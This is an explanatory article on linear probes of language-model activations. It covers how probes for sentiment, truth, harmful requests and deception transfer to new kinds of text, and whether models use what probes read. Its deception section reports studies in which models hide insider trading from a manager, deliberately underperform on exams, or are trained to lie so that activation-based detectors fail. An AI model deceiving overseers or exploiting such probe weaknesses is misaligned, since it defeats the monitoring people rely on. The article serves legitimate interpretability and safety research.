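A classifier that used only essay length, sentence length and word length scored 0.446 on the familiar collections and 0.336 on the new ones. The probes' average lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of the benefit of using the language model's activations was limited to collections the probes had trained on. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan think the probes had learned features, such as topic and language, that correlate with proficiency in particular collections.

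Some of the drop could still come from misplaced thresholds, because the agreement score depends on where a probe puts the boundaries between levels. The collections also differ in how levels were assigned and in which levels are common. The Italian one has 394 essays at level B1 and only 2 at B2. Ranking essays within each collection would separate these causes better.

### When the context changes the encoding

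So far, the sentiment itself has been in the same direction in reviews and plain sentences. A model could also encode part of it differently in each context. Let s be +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, and let c be +1 for reviews and −1 for plain sentences. Suppose the activation is

x = s·u + s·c·v

where u and v are perpendicular vectors. The first part encodes sentiment in the same way everywhere. The second part flips between reviews and plain sentences.

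All the training reviews have c = +1, so positive reviews are at u + v and negative ones at −(u + v). A probe trained on them learns the direction u + v, and nothing in the training data could tell it that the two parts will ever come apart. A plain positive sentence is at u − v. If we use u + v as the weights and set b to 0, its score is

(u + v) · (u − v) = |u|² − |v|²

A positive review scores |u|² + |v|². With u of length 1, the scores are:

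| Length of v | Positive review | Plain positive sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | −1.25 |

When v has length 0.5, the probe still labels the plain sentence correctly, but with a smaller margin. With a threshold of 1, chosen to avoid false alarms, it would detect the review but miss the plain sentence. When v is as long as u, plain praise and plain criticism both score 0, so the probe can't distinguish them. When v is longer than u, the probe ranks plain criticism above plain praise, so no threshold can classify both correctly.

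Even a short v can affect accuracy when the activations are noisy. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, and v has length 0.5. The probe along u + v is 98.7% accurate on reviews and 91.0% on plain sentences. A probe along u alone would be 97.7% accurate on both, but someone who tested only on reviews would choose the probe along u + v.

### Do models encode such combinations?

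The product s·c indicates whether sentiment and context match. Its opposite is the exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features is true. As with negation at layer 0, a linear probe can't compute XOR from separate directions for the two features, so it can read XOR only if the model has already computed it.

Combining "not" with the word after it is obviously useful in a language model. Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, suggested that models also encode XORs that have no obvious use. Samuel Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, thought this very unlikely and ran an informal experiment to refute it.

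Marks used true and false statements about which country a city is in, together with their negations. He put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest, and trained linear probes on the activation at the final full stop, in a middle layer of Llama-2-13B. The probes could detect whether the text began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and the XOR of the two. In every case he tried, probes for XORs had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

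He then checked two possible explanations. First, he subtracted the averages of the negated and unnegated statements separately, which left no linear difference between the two groups. A probe could still detect the XOR of "Alice" and "not" even though it could no longer detect "not" itself. Second, he shuffled the model's weights to see whether XORs would appear by chance in any large network, and concluded that chance was probably not the explanation.

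His result was worrying because it seemed to imply that linear probes should hardly ever work on new kinds of text. Suppose we train a truth probe only on statements about geography. On those statements, the XOR of "true" and "about geography" is always the opposite of "true", so the probe should learn both directions. If the two are equally strong, they cancel on any other topic and the probe does no better than chance, as in the middle row of the table above. Avoiding this would require training data that varies in every feature the model represents, including the irrelevant ones.

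Real probes usually do much better than that. Marks found that a truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on those beginning with "Bob:", though a probe trained on unnegated statements did less well on negated ones. Shah replied that the basic feature may be stronger than the XOR. If the basic feature is twice as strong, it outweighs the reversed part, and the probe gives the right answer with a little less confidence. In the first row of the table, for example, the score falls from 1.25 to 0.75.

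Marks's data give Shah's reply some support. The presence of "not" and the presence of "Alice" were among the three directions along which the activations varied most, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth direction onwards. It is less clear why basic features should always be stronger, and none of the explanations fully satisfied Marks.

Another researcher tried to repeat the result with sentiment by putting "Alice" or "Bob" before Amazon reviews and training probes on a different model. The probes for the name and for sentiment were each at least 90% accurate, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75%. He had low confidence in these preliminary figures, but they are the most relevant to sentiment. If the noise is equal in every direction, they imply that v is at most about half as long as u. A sentiment probe would then still work when "Alice" changes to "Bob", with some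 loss of confidence. The change from a review to a plain sentence is much bigger, and nobody in this debate measured the length of v for that change.

A model's encoding of a concept can reverse. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this for truth in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, working mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They fitted a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes/no questions asked with no earlier conversation, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" When they then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers, the incorrect answers scored higher than the correct ones.

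To check that the direction wasn't just tracking which answer the model should give, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data. The direction then had to separate true from false answers in both settings. It still reversed in a conversation about whether the model is conscious, but only for questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" Answers to basic science questions mostly kept their order.

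They measured the reversal by subtracting each incorrect answer's score from the correct answer's score and adding up the differences. The constant b cancels out in the subtraction, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the negative total. The direction itself gave incorrect answers higher scores, on average, for those questions.

A complete reversal seems unlikely for "I love this." In the conversations, the context gave the model a reason to treat different answers as correct, and unrelated questions were mostly unaffected. A text not being a film review gives the model no reason to treat praise as criticism. A weaker score, such as 0.75 instead of 1.25, is more plausible, but it would cause an error only if the threshold was already badly placed or the sentence was unusual in some other way.

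## Do probes for truth, harm and deception miss plain cases too?

Probes for truth and harm also miss plain cases, and the evidence for this is stronger than it is for sentiment. A truth probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" can fail on "Paris is not in France". Probes for harmful requests missed most of the openly harmful ones in two standard test sets, although the models classified nearly all of them as harmful when prompted. Deception probes also transfer badly between some datasets, but deception usually depends on a whole scenario, so these failures are weaker evidence about plain cases.

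### "Paris is not in France"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained truth probes on LLaMA-30b, using true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. They tested the probes on scientific facts, a topic left out of training, and then on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." The probes were small four-layer neural networks, so the results below are not for linear probes.

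| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would get 50% right. A probe unaffected by "not" would give each negated statement the same label as the original and get roughly 18% right. The probes scored between these two figures, so "not" apparently changed some of their answers, but too few.

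For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the original facts, which are the test statements without their "not". The probes were still only slightly better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned something that coincides with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "commonly believed". More training data can rule out some of these alternatives but not all, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of.

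They also tried contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no truth labels. It trains a probe on statements paired with their negations, and requires the two probabilities in each pair to be far apart and add up to about 1. But a probe can satisfy both requirements by detecting "not". At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one, and its accuracy was 55%.

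### A second direction that reverses

Linear probes fail on negation too. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fitted a direction to true and false statements about cities in Llama-3-8B. It also separated true scientific facts from false ones, but it didn't work on negated statements. Their explanation is that the model encodes truth along two directions:

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

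Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. True statements always lie further along t_G than false ones. Along t_P, the same holds for affirmative statements, but the order is reversed when the statements are negated. The invented example in the previous section had the same form, with part of the sentiment flipping between reviews and plain sentences, but Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from real activations.

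To see how this makes a probe fail, suppose that t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 1.2), and μ has been subtracted from every activation. A mean-difference probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction t_G + t_P, so its weights are (1, 1.2).

| Statement | Truth | Activation | Score of the affirmative-only probe | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | True | (1, 1.2) | 2.44 | 1 |
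| "Paris is in Spain." | False | (−1, −1.2) | −2.44 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in France." | False | (−1, 1.2) | 0.44 (wrong) | −1 |
| "Paris is not in Spain." | True | (1, −1.2) | −0.44 (wrong) | 1 |

The second entry is 1.2 for both statements about France and −1.2 for both about Spain. It depends on whether Paris belongs with the country, and adding "not" doesn't change it. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that models might encode such a feature, which they called "close association".

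The text's plausibility could play a similar role. Llama-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth correlated with the text's log probability at 0.85 for the affirmative versions but at −0.63 for the negated ones. A probe that relied on plausibility would therefore do well on the affirmative statements and tend to mislabel the negated ones.

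As in the invented sentiment example, the outcome depends on how long the reversing part is relative to the stable one, and this ratio seems to change from layer to layer. In Llama-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, then at right angles to it, and finally the same in later layers. A probe trained on affirmative statements should therefore get negated ones backwards in the early layers, do no better than chance where the directions are at right angles, and work in the later layers.

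A linear probe can still detect truth despite t_P. Bürger and colleagues separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 using t_G alone, even with affirmative and negated statements mixed together. Logistic regression trained on both kinds reached 94.6% accuracy on topics left out of training. Bürger and colleagues also found a similar pair of directions in five other models.

It isn't clear why adding negations helped Levinstein and Herrmann so much less. They had negations from only one topic, whereas Bürger and colleagues had equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements from each of five topics. Levinstein and Herrmann also read the last few layers, while Bürger and colleagues chose the layer where true and false statements were farthest apart.

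Bürger and colleagues also found that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs along t_G. Their classifier therefore adjusts the cut-off using a second number that measures whether the statement contains a negation.

The activations also contain information outside t_G and t_P that can predict the label. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the training activations, a new linear direction could still separate true from false statements about cities. When they trained it on affirmative and negated city statements, it failed on other topics. A probe trained only on cities could pick up some of this topic-specific information, and you couldn't tell from its test score.

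### Where truth probes transfer

The best evidence for a general truth direction is that probes can work on statements that have almost nothing in common with their training data. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. In Llama-2-13B and 70B, accuracy was above 95% with every training method they tried.

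Part of that success could come from plausibility, because truth correlated at 0.95 with log probability in the Spanish statements. But plausibility can't explain all the results, because truth probes in the 70B model often did well on datasets where true statements tended to be improbable. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on those datasets.

Transfer also improved with model size. In Llama-2-13B, true and false statements containing "larger than" separated in the opposite direction from those containing "smaller than", but in the 70B model both sets separated in the same direction. Probes may therefore fail on a plain statement in a small model but not in a larger one.

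*How well do truth probes generalise?*, an informal study posted on a forum, covers a wider range of texts. It used about 1,500 linear probes, trained on Llama-2-13b-chat with eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. In some datasets, each text was a film or product review followed by a claim about its sentiment, and the probe had to detect whether the claim was true.

The study divided each probe's accuracy on a new dataset by the best accuracy that any probe trained on that dataset achieved. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the best accuracy. A mean-difference probe did best, recovering 92.8% on average. These figures are less impressive than they look, because guessing between two answers would recover 53% if the best probe trained on the new dataset were 95% accurate.

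The study also did little to test the probes' thresholds. For nearly all the datasets, it counted a probe as correct if the probe scored the true answer to a question higher than the false one. A probe could do well on this test even if its threshold was so low that it labeled every answer true.

Correcting the mean difference with Σ⁻¹, as linear discriminant analysis does, improved a probe's accuracy on its own dataset but lowered it on others. A co-author of *The Geometry of Truth* reported the same pattern in a comment on the study. This result bears directly on the argument that an accurate probe can tilt away from its concept.

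Bürger and colleagues found something similar when they tested probes on lies. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct roles such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, and collected 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. Logistic regression had been slightly more accurate than the mean difference on simple statements about new topics (94.6% against 92.2%). On the role-play replies, it got 79%, the mean difference got 90.5%, and their own classifier got 93.8%. Logistic regression's accuracy varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 8 points, but the results still suggest that whatever gave it a small advantage on familiar kinds of text also made it less accurate on the role-play replies.

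*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a reason why a model might develop a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Information about whether the preceding text was true therefore helped the network predict what came next. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly. Experiments on pretrained language models supported this explanation.

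### Harmful requests

The study of harmful-request probes *False Sense of Security* is the clearest measurement of linear probes missing plain cases. It trained linear SVMs on the last token's activation in the last layer. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The study then tested each probe on harmless prompts from another collection, Dolly, and on harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. These are four of the 14 combinations of model and training set:

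| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar sources | Dolly prompts wrongly flagged | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

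Qwen2.5-14B with BeaverTailsEval had the best results on both harmful test sets but still missed more than half of the requests. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain the failures. At this threshold, the Gemma probe flagged a tenth of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench requests. In nine of the 14 combinations, the probe flagged a larger share of the Dolly prompts than of the HarmBench requests.

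The likely cause is how the prompts are phrased. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca largely of instructions, so a probe could separate them by learning that questions are harmful and instructions are harmless. AdvBench's harmful requests are mostly instructions, so such a probe would classify them as harmless.

Several controls support the view that the probes relied on wording and format:

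- A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar sources. High accuracy there doesn't require a language model's activations at all.
- GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests to make them harmless while keeping their structure, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests.
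- After GPT-4o rephrased these harmless requests to change their structure too, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly.
- On XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

The rephrasing result is weaker evidence than it seems. The probes in these tests were trained on the original harmful requests, so they might classify a rephrased request as harmless just because it no longer resembles them. The bread example is more convincing because the probes classified it as harmful even though nothing harmful remained.

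Changing the layer didn't solve the problem. Probes on the first, middle and last layers caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench requests in the three models tested. Logistic regression and a small neural network also classified only about 23% to 30% of the rewritten requests correctly.

By contrast, when asked directly, three of the models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful requests as harmful. But we can't conclude that the activations given to the probes already contained this judgement, because asking a model about harm may lead it to compute something it otherwise wouldn't.

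Training probes on more closely matched safe and unsafe prompts may help. Tsatsos's probes, which were trained on such prompts from XSTest, still ranked toxic prompts from another source well above ordinary instructions.

### Deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested linear probes on replies by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained the probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on simple role-playing scenarios. The tests included cases where the model hid insider trading from its manager or deliberately did badly on an exam (sandbagging). AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the best probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies.

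An informal test in 2026 used Apollo's texts with five smaller Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The experimenter trained each logistic regression probe on one of three datasets (role-playing, insider trading or sandbagging) and tested it on the other two. The average AUROC on held-out examples from the same dataset was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. The average across the 30 tests on a different dataset was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

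Probes trained on role-playing got the sandbagging replies backwards in all five models, with an AUROC between 0.157 and 0.273. Reversing the scores would raise this to between 0.73 and 0.84, but nobody would know to reverse them without labelled sandbagging examples. The other 25 results still average only 0.52.

The format of the replies may be part of the cause. The role-playing replies are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging replies answer multiple-choice questions. Even in the 1-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on sandbagging had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on that dataset, which suggests it may have learned an easy shortcut.

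The experimenter doesn't claim that these results refute Apollo's. The 70B model wrote all the replies, so the smaller models were reading another model's deception rather than deceiving anyone themselves. They may also represent deception less clearly than the 70B model does.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to improve transfer by restricting which directions a probe can use. In the truth example, a probe that could use t_G but not t_P would classify negated statements correctly even if trained only on affirmative ones. However, it is hard to know which directions to keep.

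They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on role-playing. First they found the 100 principal components of the training activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Then they tried different ways of choosing a few of these components and trained a probe on the activations' projections on them. These are the AUROCs on two of their target datasets, one with reports about insider trading and one with sandbagging:

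| Directions available to the probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| 13 to 15 components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

For the last row, the method repeatedly added whichever component most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset. The score is therefore an upper limit rather than a fair estimate of transfer to unseen data. But the probe's weights came entirely from the role-playing data, so those activations must contain directions that also detect deception well in the target dataset, even though ordinary training doesn't find them.

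The language model had no access to the target data. It read the role-playing texts with the highest and lowest values on each component, described how they differed, and rated how well that difference should generalise. Using these ratings closed 78% of the gap to the upper limit on insider trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. Picking the components that the original probe weighted most heavily didn't help, because those were the ones that failed to transfer.

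Yoo and Skapars's unrestricted probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, while the informal test got 0.157 with the same model and datasets. Yoo and Skapars rescaled the activations and read layer 15, which earlier work had chosen because it transferred well. The informal test read a layer about a quarter of the way up. The reversal is therefore not a fixed property of the model, and changing the layer or preprocessing may be enough to remove it.

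A much larger test by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, covered 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and gives some support to the idea that scale helps. When prompts led the models to lie, all four lie detectors, including two activation probes, tended to work better on more capable models. But the probes did much worse on 13 models the researchers had trained to lie. *Did you lie*, a post about the study, reports that the median balanced accuracy of the detectors based on activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65.

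Even a perfect truth probe could miss deception, because a statement can be misleading without being false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models can reliably deceive with such statements.

### Which failures resemble the sentiment case?

| Concept | What caused or probably caused the failure | Where transfer succeeded |
|---|---|---|
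| Truth | Negation | From number comparisons to Spanish translations, and from simple statements to role-played lies |
| Harm | Alarming vocabulary, and phrasing that differed between datasets | From XSTest to toxic prompts mixed with ordinary instructions |
| Deception | Probably dataset format, and training a model to lie | From simple instructions and scenarios to insider trading and sandbagging in a 70B model |

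Negation causes errors in both truth and sentiment probes, and adding negated examples to the training data can largely fix them. But negation can't explain an error on "I love this.", which contains none.

The move from film reviews to "I love this." is more like the change of format that hurt the harm and deception probes. But the harm probes' harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, so any difference between the collections helped to predict the label. In SST-2, positive and negative sentences come from the same kind of review, so format is much less useful for predicting the label. We should therefore expect a sentiment probe to miss far fewer plain sentences than the harm probes missed plain requests. We should be somewhat cautious, though, because the deception probes transferred badly even though their honest and deceptive replies came from the same datasets.

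## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Researchers test for use by changing the activations and checking whether the model's output changes. Such tests suggest that small models rely on a sentiment direction for film reviews. Results for emotion directions are mixed, and a direction can pass one kind of test and fail another. None of these studies separately examined the sentences that a probe gets wrong.

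### Four combinations

A concept can be decodable, used, both or neither. The answer can change with the layer and the task.

| Decodable? | Used? | Example | If sentiment were like this, missing "I love this." would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Sentiment in Pythia-2.8b, where ablation removed most of the model's accuracy above chance | The model may share the error, or the probe's cut-off or direction may be slightly wrong |
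| Yes | No | Where phrases start and end, in the last layer of BERT | The error tells us nothing about the model's own answer |
| No | Yes | Whether "not" reverses an adjective, at layer 0 | The probe was bound to miss some sentences, and the model may handle them well |
| No | No | Whether a sentence has an odd number in the dataset's file | The probe is guessing |

The negation example comes from Leung's probes, which failed at layer 0 but succeeded at layer 8. The later layers must have computed the answer from information that was already present at layer 0 in a form no linear probe could read.

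### Could the probe learn any labels?

Before asking whether the model uses a concept, we need to know that the probe's accuracy comes from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using the random-label test mentioned earlier. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred.

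| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was barely better than the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. But the linear probe memorised a lot too. A sentiment probe could similarly learn a list of words from its training reviews and miss praise that uses other words. That wouldn't explain a miss on "love", which is common in reviews.

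Random tags are an odd baseline, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a 2020 critique, points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the task rewards pure memorisation.

A newer control tests whether a probe also reads more than something correlated with the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. At the main layers, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Similarly, shuffling sentiment labels within each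 film genre would test whether a sentiment probe reads more than genre.

Even a probe that passes every such control may be reading something that the model ignores.

### Removing what the probe reads

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting information about it from the model's activations. They trained a linear classifier for the property, removed the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until the classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common class. Then they had BERT predict words from the remaining activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

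BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. Its accuracy was this high because it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
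| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information from BERT did not hurt its performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much BERT's performance depended on the property, although six is a small sample for a correlation.

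The result for phrase boundaries depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to guess, its accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point each time. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess the word from context.

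The paper's conclusion that BERT needs grammatical relations is less convincing. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. When the word was hidden, accuracy was 4.67% after either removal.

Deleting a concept can also delete whatever correlates with it, as Kumar and colleagues found with race and sentiment. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing the relations must have taken out much more than their labels.

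They also write that a model can't use information if a probe for it does no better than chance. This is too strong for linear probes, which may perform at chance on information the model can use, as with negation at layer 0.

### Reading, steering and ablating

Researchers can do three things with a unit direction d and an activation x:

- **read** the value d · x
- **steer**, by changing x to x + a·d, where a is the size of the push
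- **ablate**, by changing x to x − (d · x)d

Suppose that positive texts are at (1, 1, 1, 0) and negative ones at (−1, −1, −1, 0). The model prefers the answer "positive" by 5 times the first entry, plus 0.5 times the second, plus 5 times the fourth. Its preference is therefore 5.5 for positive texts and −5.5 for negative ones. Here is what happens when we take each entry in turn as the direction:

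| Direction | Value for positive / negative text | Preference on negative text after adding 2 | After adding 12 | Preference on positive text after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | 1 / −1 | 4.5 | 54.5 | 0.5 |
| Entry 2 | 1 / −1 | −4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Entry 3 | 1 / −1 | −5.5 | −5.5 | 5.5 |
| Entry 4 | 0 / 0 | 4.5 | 54.5 | 5.5 |

A probe could read sentiment perfectly from any of the first three entries, but the model does not use entry 3. Entry 4 steers the model well even though it contains no sentiment.

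Entry 2 is the easiest to misjudge because it reads sentiment perfectly and steering along it can change the model's answer. But that change takes a push six times the natural difference between the two texts, and ablating entry 2 has little effect on the answer. Steering tests whether a push along a direction is enough to change the model's behaviour, while ablation tests whether that behaviour depends on the direction.

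An informal experiment from 2026 found such gaps in real models. In Gemma-2, a mean-difference direction could be used to detect and steer refusals, but ablating it raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points instead of lowering it. A logistic regression direction passed all three tests (detection, steering and ablation). For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Llama-3, the mean-difference direction passed all three, but ablating the logistic regression direction had no clear effect. So neither way of training a probe reliably finds a direction that the behavior depends on.

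Steering towards an emotion can also fail even when a probe can read that emotion. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, studied Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. At layer 8, a linear probe classified speech as angry, happy or surprised with 66% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Kuli computed a steering direction for each emotion by subtracting the average activation for neutral speech from the average for that emotion. When Moshi was steered towards anger, a separate emotion classifier gave "happy" an average probability of 0.328 and "angry" 0.177. When it was steered towards surprise, the averages were 0.463 for "happy" and 0.136 for surprise. Four random directions of the same size had little effect.

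The likely reason is that the three directions share a large component that distinguishes each emotion from neutral speech but not from the other two emotions. Removing half of this component put anger ahead of happiness, 0.288 to 0.162, but made surprise worse. The probe could use differences between the emotions that these steering directions mostly lacked.

### Emotion directions and sentiment

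*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* applied all three tests to sentiment in the 0.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The researchers used 7,417 texts from GoEmotions, a dataset of short comments, each labelled with one of eight emotions. They computed a direction for each emotion by taking its average activation and subtracting the average of the other seven. The eight directions add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions.

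They also made "denoised" versions by removing the main direction along which neutral texts vary. That one direction accounted for over 99% of the variation in neutral texts.

Classifying text from the emotion scores worked well. Logistic regression on just the eight scores classified tweets from the TweetEval benchmark with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger one. On SST-2, accuracy was 81.9% and 79.1%, respectively. Probes on seven random dimensions reached between 53% and 63%, and probes on the full activation reached between 89% and 93%. Denoising made almost no difference.

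Denoising greatly improved **steering**. The researchers subtracted the average of the four negative emotions from the average of the four positive ones to get a single valence direction. They pushed activations along it by up to 5% of their length and measured the change in the model's sentiment margin. On SST-2 in the larger model, the raw direction moved the margin by 0.34, less than the best of 50 random directions (0.47). The probes' accuracy had not indicated that the raw direction would steer so badly. The denoised direction moved the margin by 1.21, and a mean-difference direction trained on sentiment labels moved it by 2.33.

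**Ablating** the whole raw emotion space lowered the larger model's accuracy from 87.5% to 77.8% on TweetEval and from 91.0% to 86.8% on SST-2. Removing seven random dimensions lowered accuracy by only about half a point on TweetEval. But this comparison is unfair because activations are much larger along the emotion directions than along random ones. In the larger model, removing the emotion space changed 8.1% of the activations' squared length, compared with 0.35% for random removal.

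The researchers therefore weakened the emotion ablation for each text until it changed the activation as much as random removal did. They compared it with 50 random spaces on 600 texts from each dataset. These are the extra percentage points of accuracy lost, with p-values in brackets:

| | Raw emotion directions | Denoised emotion directions |
|---|---|---|
| TweetEval, 0.5B | 2.39 (0.002) | 2.23 (0.0008) |
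| TweetEval, 3B | 1.10 (0.042) | 1.19 (0.048) |
| SST-2, 0.5B | 0.66 (0.30) | 0.15 (0.57) |
| SST-2, 3B | 0.57 (0.11) | 0.40 (0.57) |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were no real one. With eight tests, one could easily look convincing by luck, so the researchers raised the p-values with the standard Holm correction. After the correction, all four TweetEval effects still had p-values below the usual limit of 0.05, but none of the SST-2 effects did.

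The evidence for the larger model is weak even on TweetEval, because a stricter set of confidence intervals included zero. The researchers had also looked at the TweetEval sample before running this comparison, and they call both analyses exploratory.

The SST-2 result doesn't rule out that the models use emotion directions to classify film reviews. The change in squared length depends on the square of the fraction removed, so the matched test must have removed only about two-fifths of the raw emotional component in the smaller model and a fifth in the larger one. About half or more of the SST-2 sentiment direction, measured by squared length, also lay outside the emotion space, so the ablation couldn't remove it. When Tigges and colleagues removed directions fitted to sentiment itself at every layer, the effects on film reviews were much larger.

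### Features that feed the probe and features that feed the output

Researchers can also trace where a direction's value comes from, instead of removing the direction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) did this for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The study replaced each model's MLPs (the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time) with an approximation built from many features, few of which are active at once. For each text, it then traced which features contributed to a mean-difference probe's score and which contributed to the model's most likely next token.

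For sentiment in Gemma, they ablated three groups of features:

| Features removed | Number | Probe score | Texts whose top next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.3 | 0% |
| Only feeding the probe | about 203 | −12.1 | 0% |
| Only feeding the next token | about 394 | 28.7 | 100% |
| Feeding both | about 174 | 0.6 | 30% |

The pattern was the same in Llama, although the sentiment probe there was only 63% accurate. Palit and colleagues conclude that the circuits that represent a concept are separate from those that produce the output.

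This doesn't show that Gemma ignores sentiment when asked about it. The output was the next token after part of a film review, which might be a comma or "the" whether the review is positive or negative. If Gemma had been asked for a verdict, many of the features that feed only the probe might have fed the output too. Counting only changes in the top token also misses smaller shifts in probability.

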